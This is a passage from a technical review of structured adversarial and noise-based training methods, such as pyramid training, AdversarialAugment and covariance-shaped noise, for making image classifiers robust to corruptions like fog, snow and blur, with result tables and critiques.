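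The random rows are a weak substitute for well-tuned noise training. Their pixel noise is limited to a few levels, which is much weaker than the Gaussian noise that worked best for Rusak and colleagues, with a standard deviation of about 128 levels. The comparison includes no transformer trained on noise that strong, so the table doesn't show that the search is better than tuned noise.

The pyramid perturbations are also much larger than the pixel ones, which could have explained the gap by itself. Herrmann and colleagues tested this by strengthening the pixel attack. It never matched the pyramid, and beyond a certain size it made the network worse on both clean and corrupted images. The pyramid's advantage therefore comes at least partly from its tiles.

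Removing levels of the pyramid gives a more surprising result:

| Levels | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 80.4 | 47.7 |
| 16-pixel tiles only | 81.2 | 50.3 |
| Pixels and 16-pixel tiles | 81.7 | 45.3 |
| Pixels, 16- and 32-pixel tiles | 81.7 | 45.0 |
| Four levels | 81.7 | 45.3 |

Perturbing tiles alone gave less robustness to corruptions than perturbing pixels alone. The opposite would be expected if what mattered were how closely the perturbations resemble smooth corruptions. One possible reason is that mCE includes the three noise corruptions, which tiles alone would hardly prepare a network for, but the main results can't confirm this because they give only the average over all 15 corruptions. Extending the reach from 16 to 32 pixels gained only 0.3 points.

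The pyramid-trained network was more robust than the pixel-trained one to random low-frequency noise. As with Yin and colleagues' fog noise, this does not necessarily mean it handles fog better.

### Dropout, augmentation and architecture

The benefit of the tiles also depends on how training handles dropout and stochastic depth, which are unrelated to spatial structure. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, and stochastic depth skips random layers. Adversarial training usually disables both for the perturbed images. Herrmann and colleagues instead switched off the same units and skipped the same layers for the clean and perturbed copies of an image, including during the search for the perturbation.

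Without dropout on the perturbed copies, pyramid training had an mCE of 54.7, worse than both pixel training under the same conditions (51.5) and ordinary training (52.5). Matching the dropout on clean and perturbed copies lowered the mCE of pyramid training by 9.7 points and that of pixel training by only 3.8. However, it also reduced the pyramid network's accuracy on renditions from 52.3% to 47.7%.

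The tiles' contribution varies a great deal between networks. In the table below, the last column is the difference between pixel and pyramid training:

| Network | Ordinary (mCE) | Pixels (mCE) | Pyramid (mCE) | Gain from tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 52.5 | 47.7 | 45.0 | 2.7 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on 384-pixel images | 58.2 | 48.6 | 47.8 | 0.8 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K | 46.7 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 2.5 |
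| ViT-Ti/16, weaker random edits | 79.2 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 0.2 |
| ViT-Ti/16, stronger random edits | 78.1 | 77.7 | 74.7 | 3.0 |
| MLP-Mixer | 58.5 | 57.7 | 52.9 | 4.8 |
| Discrete ViT | 49.4 | 48.9 | 47.3 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.9 | 66.9 | 66.8 | 0.1 |

The two rows for ViT-Ti/16, a much smaller transformer, show that the source of the improvement depends heavily on the other augmentation. Pixel training achieved almost the whole improvement with weaker augmentation but almost none of it with stronger augmentation, where the tiles appear to account for nearly all of it.

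The tiles added 0.1 points on ResNet-50, the most important model for comparison with the earlier methods. ResNet-50's mCE with the tiles is 66.8, higher than the 61 of ANT3x3 with stylised training, though ANT3x3 has an advantage on the noise corruptions. The transformers could gain more partly because ViT-B/16 cuts every picture into 16-pixel patches, which line up exactly with tiles of 16 and 32 pixels. Some of the gain would then come from the fit between the perturbation and the architecture, not from any likeness to weather.

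With training settings chosen for each benchmark, the pyramid network reached an mCE of 41.4 on ImageNet-C without extra data, which was the best published result at the time.

### One perturbation for every image

Pyramid training is slow because each of the five attack steps needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, which then trains on two copies of every image. In *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured 88.9 hours for pyramid training of a small transformer, ViT-S/16, on eight graphics processors, compared with 12.7 hours for ordinary training.

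Their cheaper version learns a single pyramid pattern and adds it to all the images:

$$\min_\theta\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big].$$

The backward pass that updates the network also provides the gradient for the pattern $\delta$, so each batch updates both without a separate search. The remaining extra computation comes from doubling the batch to include both clean and perturbed images. Training takes 26.6 hours, 70% less than the five-step version.

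| Training | Hours | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.7 | 79.8 | 42.2 |
| Pyramid, one step | 36.5 | 79.5 | 40.4 |
| Pyramid, three steps | 61.8 | 80.2 | 38.9 |
| Pyramid, five steps | 88.9 | 80.1 | 38.8 |
| Universal pyramid, ε = 8/255 | 26.6 | 80.3 | 41.0 |
| Universal pyramid, ε = 12/255 | 26.6 | 80.0 | 40.4 |

(These mCE values are comparable only with each other. An ordinary ViT-S/16 starts at 42.2 here, well below the 52.5 of the larger network in the original study, so the two groups may have calculated the score differently.)

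On clean images, the universal pattern does as well as the per-image search. Against corruptions, it achieves about a third to a half of the five-step version's gain, depending on $\varepsilon$. At the larger $\varepsilon$, it matches the one-step version in three quarters of the time. Chiang and colleagues found that the universal pattern raises the network's error far less during training than per-image perturbations do, so a strong adversary seems to matter more for robustness to corruptions than for clean accuracy.

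They also trained with a universal pattern that had no tiles. Clean accuracy was then 0.04 to 0.21 points below that of ordinary training at all five values of $\varepsilon$ they report. With the pyramid, it was above that of ordinary training at all six values, by up to 0.44 points. They credit the whole improvement in clean accuracy to the tiles. They report no corruption scores for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the tiles also account for the lower mCE. The only evidence comes from Rusak and colleagues, who tested an AlexNet trained on universal perturbations without tiles and found that its accuracy on the non-noise corruptions fell slightly.

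Training on the clean images is just as necessary. When Chiang and colleagues dropped the clean-image term from the objective, accuracy fell to 78.1%, below that of ordinary training.

### Perturbing the weights of an image-to-image network

A pyramid perturbation adds a pattern to the image at any tile size, whereas fog and blur alter the existing image content. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg et al., 2021) uses AdversarialAugment (AdA) to produce changes of the latter kind. AdA passes each training image through a second network that normally returns a near copy of its input, and the adversary alters that network's weights until the copy is hard to classify.

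They use two such corruption networks, EDSR and a compressive autoencoder. EDSR was built to enlarge pictures, and changing its weights shifts colours while keeping fine detail. The autoencoder reduces a picture to a compact code and reconstructs it, and changing its weights removes fine detail. A convolutional network applies the same weights all over the picture, so changing a few of them affects every region, in a way that depends on what the region contains.

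Let $c_\phi$ be the corruption network, with weights $\phi_i$ in layer $i$, and let $\delta_i$ be the change to those weights. The training problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}L\big(\theta,\,c_{\phi+\delta}(x),\,y\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\nu\,\|\phi_i\|_2\ \text{ for every layer } i.$$

This limit is the first safeguard for the image's content. With $\nu=0.015$, a layer's weights can change by at most 1.5% of their norm. Without the limit, the adversary could set all the weights to zero and return a blank image. The limit is also much easier to enforce than the one in perceptual adversarial training.

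Even within the limit, a few images come out too damaged to use, so there is a second safeguard. It compares the corrupted image $\hat x$ with the original using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how well two pictures agree in local brightness, contrast and structure. If they differ too much, AdA mixes the original back in:

$$x_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\,x+\gamma\,\hat x .$$

It computes the similarity for nine values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, fits a quadratic curve to the results, and picks the largest $\gamma$ at which the curve meets the threshold. This gives only approximately the most corrupted blend that is still acceptable, because the curve doesn't always fit well.

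Calian and colleagues also show that, under idealised conditions, the method's error on random corruptions goes to zero as the training set grows. The main condition is that the corruption network can produce every corruption in the test without changing the correct label. To check how nearly this holds, they searched for weight changes that turn clean CIFAR-10 images into their corrupted versions. The networks reproduced most corruptions well, but snow and brightness changes less well. The search only mildly penalised large weight changes instead of applying the 1.5% limit used in training, so some corruptions it reproduced may still not be possible during training.

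### What AdA adds to the methods it is combined with

AdA's best-known result is an mCE of 7.83% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 10.90% for the best published AugMix network and 23.51% for perceptual adversarial training. On this benchmark Calian and colleagues average the error rates without dividing by AlexNet's, so 7.83% means 92.17% accuracy. The comparison with perceptual adversarial training is uneven because that network was trained to resist attacks and misclassified 17.6% of clean images, more than twice AdA's error rate on corrupted ones.

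The 7.83% figure is for AdA combined with AugMix and DeepAugment. DeepAugment passes images through the same two image-to-image networks, but randomly distorts the networks' weights and activations with hand-written operations, such as flipping signs or shuffling channels. The table gives errors in percent, except for clean accuracy. All the networks are ResNet-50s from the same study, and DeepAugment supplies ten altered copies of each image. The non-noise column averages the reported errors.

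| Training | Clean accuracy | All 15 corruptions | 12 non-noise | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 25.2 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| AugMix | 96.1 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| AdA | 96.2 | 12.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| AdA and AugMix | 96.3 | 8.8 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| DeepAugment | 95.6 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 7.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 95.2 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| All three | 94.9 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 8.7 |

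Adding AdA to the other two methods lowered the error from 8.11% to 7.83%. A difference that small may be due to chance. When Calian and colleagues retrained the full combination with four other values of $\nu$, its error ranged from 7.99% to 8.41% with no clear trend.

The record also understates AdA because the noise corruptions dominate it. On the 12 non-noise corruptions, AugMix without AdA had an error of 11.8%. Adding AdA reduced this to 7.4%, as low as the full combination's error, with better clean accuracy. Two fifths of the improvement came from frosted glass, where the error fell from 32.8% to 10.9%, and most of the rest came from pixelation, compression, frost and snow. Adding AdA did not reduce the error on fog.

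By itself, though, AdA lowered the error on fog from 10.0% to 8.8% and on contrast from 17.2% to 11.0%, whereas standard adversarial training had raised both. This may be because AdA transforms the image instead of adding a perturbation to it.

It is less clear how much the adversarial search contributes. DeepAugment gets similar results from the same networks without an adversary, and beats AdA when each is used alone. The closest control would be to train a classifier with random weight changes within AdA's 1.5% limit, but Calian and colleagues don't report one. Most of the gain probably comes from the kind of change these networks make. These changes are spatially correlated, but they also shift colours, blur the image and depend on the image, and no experiment separates the effects of these properties.

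The result on ImageNet is weaker. With images reduced to 128 pixels to save computation, adding AdA to DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the mCE from 70.1 to 67.4, but clean accuracy dropped from 71.6% to 67.3%. The whole gain comes from JPEG compression, where the error fell from 72.0% to 44.8%. The network without AdA was unusually bad at this corruption, compared with an error of 55.9% for ordinary training. The average error on the other 14 corruptions was 52.9% without AdA and 53.1% with it, and the error on fog rose from 37.5% to 44.0%.

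### Projected gradients and learned models of weather

Another way to make a structured perturbation is to take an ordinary adversarial gradient and keep only the part that corresponds to a natural change. *Data Augmentation via Structured Adversarial Perturbations* (Luo, Mobahi and Bengio, 2020) does this for geometric changes, which move parts of the picture, and photometric changes, which recolour it.

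For the geometric change, they first compute a list $d$ from the loss gradient and the slope of the image at each pixel. It shows how moving the content at that pixel would affect the loss. They then choose the motion $v$ that raises the loss most, with penalties on large motions and on neighbouring pixels that move differently. The solution is

$$v=-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,(I+\gamma P)^{-1}d,$$

where $P$ measures the differences between neighbours, $\alpha$ limits the size of the motion and $\gamma$ sets its smoothness. Multiplying by $(I+\gamma P)^{-1}$ blurs the list $d$, much as the covariance matrix in Roth and colleagues' penalty blurs the gradient. In a single row of pixels with large $\gamma$, the influence of one pixel on another at distance $r$ even falls off in the same way as their test noise, roughly as $\exp(-r/\sqrt{\gamma})$. Here, however, the smooth quantity is a motion, so the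 result is a gently warped photograph with no added haze. The photometric version similarly looks for a recolouring that raises the loss while leaving flat areas flat.

The best version in each experiment improved clean accuracy on three small-image datasets by 0.04 to 0.19 points over the strongest baseline. Luo and colleagues didn't test corruptions or compare their warps with random smooth ones, so these results aren't evidence that structure in the perturbations gives robustness to corruptions. Recolouring also needs a large matrix for every image, so it is hard to use on bigger datasets.

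The most direct way to make training changes resemble snow is to learn them from pictures of snow. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, train an image-translation network on two sets of unlabelled photographs, for example road signs in clear weather and in snow. The sets need not show the same signs. The resulting model of natural variation, $G(x,\delta)$, takes an image and a list $\delta$ of eight numbers that control how the snow looks, and returns a snowy version of the image. The classifier then trains on

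$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in[0,1]^8}L\big(\theta,\,G(x,\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Norm-bounded training is the special case $G(x,\delta)=x+\delta$ with a limit on the norm of $\delta$. When $\delta$ has only eight entries, the adversary can search for a bad value by taking gradient steps, or by trying several random values and keeping the one with the highest loss. A third version trains on random values without searching.

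Robey and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 30 points over their baselines on parts of ImageNet-C, far more than any noise-based method achieved on non-noise corruptions. But the translation network must be trained on snowy images before it can add snow to others, so the training procedure already includes examples of the test condition. The gain shows the value of those examples and can't be credited to spatial correlation. The examples need not come from the classifier's own dataset, since a translation network trained on one dataset also improved robustness when the group used it to train classifiers on another.

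## Tests on perturbations that training did not include

Preble and colleagues made a small network far more robust to motion blur, snow and other natural image changes by injecting noise shaped by each change. Most of the benefit disappeared when they tested the network on a change other than the one used to shape the noise. Robey and colleagues had already shown, using a learned model of snow, that a network can gain a lot when its training includes the test condition. There is much weaker evidence that structured training helps with unanticipated conditions.

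### Noise shaped by the network's own responses

Preble and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 grey pictures of clothing, and a network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers. After ordinary training, they proceeded in four steps:

1. Pass the training images through the network twice, once clean and once altered (by motion blur, for example), and record the activations of the second convolutional layer.
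2. Compute the covariance matrix $C$ of the differences between altered and clean activations.
3. Freeze all layers up to and including that one, and add Gaussian noise with covariance $C$ to its output.
4. Retrain the later layers for ten epochs on clean images, with the noise switched on.

In training, the later layers receive only clean images. The internal representations of these images vary most in the directions the alteration would push them, so the layers learn to rely less on those directions.

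Preble and colleagues compared the full matrix with its diagonal alone and with the identity matrix, which gives every unit the same variance. All three had the same average variance per unit,

$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{ii},$$

where $n$ is the number of units in the layer. This is the equal-strength comparison that the ANT experiments lacked. The table gives accuracy in percent at $v=0.5$, averaged over ten runs, on moderately strong alterations of the same kind as the one used to compute $C$:

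| Alteration | Full covariance | Diagonal | Identity | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 64 | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| Snow | 79 | 56 | 49 | 50 |
| Brightness | 84 | 61 | 44 | 57 |
| Contrast | 49 | 18 | 16 | 23 |
| Gaussian noise | 82 | 70 | 62 | 59 |
| Impulse noise | 82 | 72 | 69 | 57 |
| Rotation | 63 | 31 | 30 | 28 |
| Black square over part of the picture | 78 | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Perspective change | 72 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
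| Elastic distortion | 77 | 79 | 79 | 79 |

Training with full-covariance noise more than doubled accuracy on motion blur at strength 4, while uncorrelated noise of the same strength had no effect. Accuracy improved on every perturbation except elastic distortion.

The gain on contrast is surprising because Yin and colleagues' fog noise, which had the same spatial frequencies as fog, made a network perform worse in fog. The two kinds of noise differ in several ways. Fog noise was based only on the typical strength of each wave, whereas the full matrix also describes which units vary together and where. Fog noise was also added to the pixels, where it could overwrite the picture before the network had extracted any features. No experiment has tested which difference matters.

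The noise in Preble and colleagues' work is correlated across filters as well as across positions in the image. Each unit in a convolutional layer belongs to one filter and one position, and the full matrix links units at different positions, units of different filters at the same position, and units that differ in both. They did not test a matrix that kept only the links between positions, which would have shown how much of the gain is spatial.

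### Robustness to attacks, and what the noise costs

Correlated noise also helped against AutoPGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. At $v=2$, accuracy was 55% with full covariance, 34% with the diagonal, 24% with the identity and 0% without noise. Preble and colleagues give these figures for an attack strength of 0.166, but their results table has 33%, 8%, 4% and 0% at a strength of 0.16. Elsewhere they report 54%, 37% and 26% for the three kinds of noise at 0.10, so the first set of figures probably belongs to that weaker attack.

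The advantage of correlated over uncorrelated noise depends on where the noise enters. Against an attack of strength 0.10, full covariance was well ahead in the second layer, but diagonal noise beat it by 56% to 49% in the first. Correlation gives no benefit against this attack if each kind of noise is added at whichever of the two layers suits it better. Full covariance was ahead in both layers only against the strongest attack tested. For motion blur, it was clearly ahead wherever the noise entered.

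Stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean images for every alteration. The best noise strength also differed between attacks and natural changes. The strongest noise, $v=2$, worked best against medium and strong gradient-based attacks, but on motion blur at severity 3 it gave only 64% accuracy, compared with 70% for $v=0.5$.

Simpler methods did as well or better against many of the attacks. Standard adversarial training reached 74% under projected gradient descent at a strength of 0.10, compared with 57% for full covariance. Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.45 to the images roughly matched structured noise against weak and moderate attacks. Combining image noise with hidden-layer noise worked better than either alone, but it narrowed the gap between structured and unstructured hidden noise.

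Preble and colleagues did not test whether training with image noise helps against natural alterations. They expect it to help little, because identity noise in the hidden layer helped little. Rusak and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since tuned Gaussian noise on the images raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the non-noise corruptions by almost five points. Training with image noise also updates the early layers, which the hidden-layer method freezes.

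An appendix repeats the attack experiment with a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The network classified more than 98% of clean images correctly, but projected gradient descent cut this to a few percent. Adding noise after the first transformer block restored some of the accuracy. Noise with full covariance did significantly better than the simpler kinds at the best noise level for each attack strength ($v=1$ for changes of up to 4/255 and $v=4$ for 8/255).

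Preble and colleagues averaged the activation changes over all image patches before computing the transformer's covariance matrix, so the matrix describes which features vary together but not which locations do. Correlation between features can evidently help against attacks without any model of how the noise varies across the image, which is another reason not to attribute the main results to spatial correlation. The appendix has only four runs per setting and no tests on natural corruptions.

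### What carries over between alterations

All these tests used the same alteration that had shaped the noise, usually at the same strength. To see whether the robustness was more general, Preble and colleagues computed the covariance from one natural alteration and tested the network on each of the others at full strength. The mismatched noise usually gave little or no benefit over no noise. The benefit was especially specific for motion blur, rotation, perspective changes and the black square.

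Training on one alteration protected against another mainly when the two were similar. Gaussian and impulse noise were largely interchangeable, and noise shaped by snow gave substantial protection against brightness changes, probably because snow also brightens the picture. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that augmentation helps most with corruptions that affect a network's features in a similar way. A single well-chosen covariance therefore seems unlikely to protect against blur, fog and snow together.

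Covariances from three gradient-based attacks gave almost the same protection against every attack tested. A covariance from the Square attack, which doesn't use gradients, worked about as well against weak gradient-based attacks but less well against strong ones.

The covariance obtained from images with plain Gaussian noise was also useful. Under AutoPGD at a strength of 0.04, it gave 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for the covariance obtained from AutoPGD. At 0.18, it gave 33%, compared with 25%. The Gaussian noise was independent across pixels, but it becomes correlated inside the network because neighbouring units receive overlapping parts of the image. A network can therefore benefit from correlated hidden noise even when the noise in the image is not spatially correlated.

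An earlier method, coloured noise injection, doesn't require choosing an alteration in advance. According to Preble and colleagues, it learns the noise covariance by backpropagation and applies the noise to the network's weights. The learned matrix is the sum of a diagonal part and a low-rank part, and the low-rank part describes a few patterns of variation shared by many weights. The method is meant to make networks robust to attacks, so it doesn't show whether a learned covariance would carry over better between natural changes.

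### Unforeseen attacks with spatial structure

ImageNet-UA tests networks on attacks that their training did not include, many of which change whole regions of a picture. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, and Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019, revised 2023) expanded it under the same title. Each attack is a function $A(x,\delta)$ that turns an image and a list of hidden variables into an altered image. The permitted results are

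$$S_x=\{A(x,\delta):\ \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The norm limits the hidden variables, so the change to the pixels can be large. Projected gradient descent searches for the $\delta$ that most misleads the network. In the snow attack, $\delta$ sets the intensity of individual snowflakes. In the wood attack, it distorts a pattern of concentric waves laid over the image. In the elastic attack, it moves pixels along a smoothed field. One entry of $\delta$ often affects many neighbouring pixels, so the changes are spatially structured whichever $\delta$ the search finds.

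The first version scored a network $M$ against an attack $A$ relative to networks trained on that same attack:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)},$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the network's accuracy at attack strength $\varepsilon_k$ and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy that adversarial training on the attack achieved. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as if it had trained on the attack. Kang and colleagues averaged this over six attacks: elastic warping, JPEG, fog, snow, Gabor noise (patches of striped texture) and a norm-bounded attack that limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

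On ImageNet-100, a network with ordinary training scored 14.0. The best network trained with the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any pixel, scored 42.3, and the best trained with the Euclidean norm scored 50.7. Euclidean training substantially improved robustness to every attack except fog, which is also a weakness of adversarial training on ImageNet-C.

Training on larger perturbations of one kind eventually reduced robustness to the others. Raising the largest pixel change permitted in training from 8 to 32 levels out of 255 increased the score against that kind of attack from 82.6 to 88.1, but lowered the average over the six unfamiliar attacks from 42.2 to 31.8. Training on both norms at once took twice the computation and raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9. A network trained on both pixel changes and elastic warps never became as robust to elastic warps as one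 trained on moderate warps alone.

Some methods raised ResNet-50's average score without using an adversary. AugMix raised it from 13.2 to 23.2, and stylised training raised it to 14.6. Adding Gaussian noise to small patches of the training images raised it to 16.2, with a better score on fog (23.9 against 15.8) and a slightly worse one on snow (10.5 against 11.9).

### Worst-case snow is a different test from snow

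Kaufmann and colleagues' version has 19 attacks and uses the average accuracy on eight of them as its main score, called UA2. People still labelled 91% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 95% of clean ones. Their comparison of ResNet-50s includes both the ImageNet-C score and the accuracy on the same eight changes without any search for the worst case (all in percent; for mCE, lower is better):

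| Training | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Eight changes, no search | Eight changes, worst case (UA2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean, ε = 5 | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |
| Adversarial, largest change, ε = 8/255 | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |

(Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels.) Norm-bounded adversarial training gives the highest accuracy when a search picks the worst-case changes, and the lowest accuracy without that search. Both columns use the same changes, so the search causes the reversal, and a good UA2 score is not evidence of robustness to natural corruptions.

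Adversarial training raised both networks' accuracy on worst-case snow from 0.1% to more than 15%, yet the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested did worse than an ordinary one on ImageNet-C's random snow. Kang and colleagues noticed that the search for worst-case snow made the flakes fainter. A few faint flakes in the right places fool a network more effectively than heavy random snowfall, so resisting them is closer to resisting an ordinary attack than to recognising objects in heavy snow.

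The advantage of Euclidean training also depends on a single attack, JPEG, which perturbs the frequency coefficients of a compressed image. On that attack, the network trained with the Euclidean norm scored 39.7%, and the one trained with the largest-change norm scored 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the two networks averaged 10.2% and 10.4%. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend Euclidean training as the stronger baseline, but these results show no general advantage for it against structured changes.

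Several methods beat norm-bounded training on UA2 (in percent):

| Dataset | Norm-bounded baseline | Clean | UA2 | Alternative | Clean | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Largest change, 4/255 | 89.3 | 37.3 | Same, with PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest change, 8/255 | 84.3 | 41.4 | Same, with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest change, 8/255 | 86.5 | 39.8 | Meta noise generator | 88.9 | 51.1 |
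| ImageNet-100 | Euclidean | 71.6 | 25.0 | Perceptual training | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | Euclidean | 71.6 | 25.0 | Perceptual training with feature penalty | 69.4 | 29.5 |

PixMix blends training images with other pictures, such as fractals. It scored only 15.0 on CIFAR-10 by itself, so it needs the adversarial training to be useful here. The feature penalty discourages variation in the network's high-level features.

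The meta noise generator learns perturbations that make a network robust to several norms at once. It is the method most similar to ANT's generator in this comparison, and it had the largest gain. Kaufmann and colleagues report a gain of about 30 points in their main text, but they measure it against a Euclidean network that scored only 21.4. The gain over the better baseline in the table is 11.3 points. They did not scale the method up to ImageNet, and neither version of the benchmark includes a score for ANT3x3 or structured gradient regularisation.

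DINOv2, a large transformer pretrained without labels and without adversarial training, had the highest score on full ImageNet, 27.7%. That score may be too high because ImageNet-UA uses projected gradient descent for all its attacks, which may miss many of the perturbations that would fool DINOv2. Under norm-bounded attacks of up to 4/255, DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy against projected gradient descent but 0% against a stronger set of attacks. The stronger attacks lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

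### Paintings, stylised images and misleading photographs

On misleading photographs (ImageNet-A), artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and stylised images, Kireev and colleagues had found a gain from ANT3x3 only on the last. Their full comparison of ImageNet-100 networks puts that gain in context (accuracy in percent):

| Training | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.9 | 33.2 | 16.6 |
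| Gaussian noise, all images | 5.8 | 31.2 | 17.1 |
| Gaussian noise, half the images | 5.7 | 32.6 | 18.9 |
| Adversarial, largest change | 5.0 | 33.2 | 18.1 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean | 5.5 | 33.2 | 17.7 |
| Fast PAT | 5.4 | 34.6 | 17.7 |
| RLAT | 6.3 | 33.1 | 17.7 |
| AugMix | 5.5 | 31.5 | 20.1 |
| ANT3x3 | 5.6 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| ANT3x3 with RLAT | 5.3 | 32.8 | 20.7 |
| Stylised training | 6.5 | 35.1 | 62.5 |
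| Stylised training with RLAT | 6.5 | 37.0 | 63.4 |

Most of the differences on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are too small to interpret. Each set covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so about 20 should be among the 100 used here. That would leave roughly 750 misleading photographs from ImageNet-A and 3,000 renditions from ImageNet-R, and chance alone could shift a score by about a point. By that standard, correlated noise had no clear effect on either set.

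On stylised images, ANT3x3 beat Gaussian noise training by 1.9 points, which is about half of ANT3x3's gain over ordinary training. ANT3x3 also had the advantage of starting from a pretrained network, so the spatial correlation of its noise may not explain even that difference. Stylised training reached 62.5% because it had trained on the same kind of images as the test used. Its gain on renditions, which it had not trained on, was much smaller but still larger than that of any noise-based method.

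Kireev and colleagues tuned every network for accuracy on ImageNet-100-C and expect that tuning on the new sets would improve all the scores. The choice of network may also matter, since adversarial training helped Herrmann and colleagues' transformer much more on ImageNet-R, even without tiles.

### One perturbation for a whole domain

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, used a different kind of structure, in which all images from the same source share perturbations. They tested it on DomainBed, a set of benchmarks in which a network trains on some domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and is tested on another, such as sketches. They reasoned that a domain's background or style, such as grass or snow, tends to repeat within and across images, so a perturbation representing it should be simple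 and shared.

Their first method, MAT, gives each domain $e$ a weighted average of $k$ patterns, and the second, LDAT, builds a single pattern from two thin matrices:

$$\delta_e=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\delta_i\quad(\text{MAT}),\qquad \delta_e=AB\quad(\text{LDAT}).$$

In MAT, the weights are non-negative and add up to one, and each pattern stays within the budget. In LDAT, $A$ has $l$ columns and $B$ has $l$ rows, so the pattern has rank at most $l$. With $l=10$, a $224 \times 224$ colour channel needs 4,480 numbers instead of 50,176. The adversary adjusts the patterns to raise the average loss over the domain, while the network trains to lower it.

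Low rank does not imply spatial correlation between neighbouring pixels. For example, a checkerboard that flips at every pixel has rank one, because it is the product of an alternating column and an alternating row, but it also has the highest possible spatial frequency. LDAT therefore limits a pattern's complexity without making it smooth like fog.

MAT's constraint is even weaker. A weighted average of patterns within the budget is also a single pattern within the budget, so as the formula is written, $k$ patterns allow no perturbations that a single pattern doesn't. Changing $k$ affects how the search moves among these perturbations.

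The gains were small except on one dataset (accuracy in percent, with a ResNet-18 on all but Colored MNIST):

| Training | PACS | OfficeHome | VLCS | NICO | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7 | 62.1 | 74.4 | 73.2 | 28.1 |
| Standard adversarial | 81.5 | 62.1 | 76.2 | 69.7 | 29.1 |
| MAT | 82.3 | 64.5 | 74.6 | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| LDAT | 82.6 | 61.0 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 52.5 |

Across five datasets, MAT improved on ordinary training by 8.3 points on average, but 7.5 of those points come from Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour predicts its label in training and is misleading in the test. Wang and colleagues chose the settings for that dataset using data from the test domain, and MAT's result still had an uncertainty of 8.1 points. On the other four datasets, MAT gained 1.0 point on average and LDAT gained 0.4, while standard adversarial training lost 0.5.

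Wang and colleagues take the effect of $k$ and $l$ as support for low-rank structure. On Colored MNIST, LDAT's accuracy fell from 52.5% at ranks between 10 and 20 to 24.9% at $l=200$ and 10.3% at $l=1{,}000$. But a 28-by-28 image can't have a rank above 28, so $l=200$ and $l=1{,}000$ impose no limit on rank. The difference in accuracy between these two settings must come from how the search behaves with larger matrices, and the same could be true of the drop from 52.5%.

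They also prove a theorem about a toy problem with two features. One always equals the label $y$, which is $1$ or $-1$. The other is spurious and equals $\beta y$ with probability $p$ and $-\beta y$ otherwise. A linear classifier starts with both weights at zero and trains by gradient descent for a limited time. With ordinary training, a known lower bound on the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature rises with $p$. With a perturbation $\delta$ shared by the domain, the corresponding bound need not keep rising, provided that

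$$2\kappa c_1+c_2+\tfrac34+\tfrac32\kappa<0,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\delta y}{2\beta},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $\beta$, $\delta$ and the classifier's margin.

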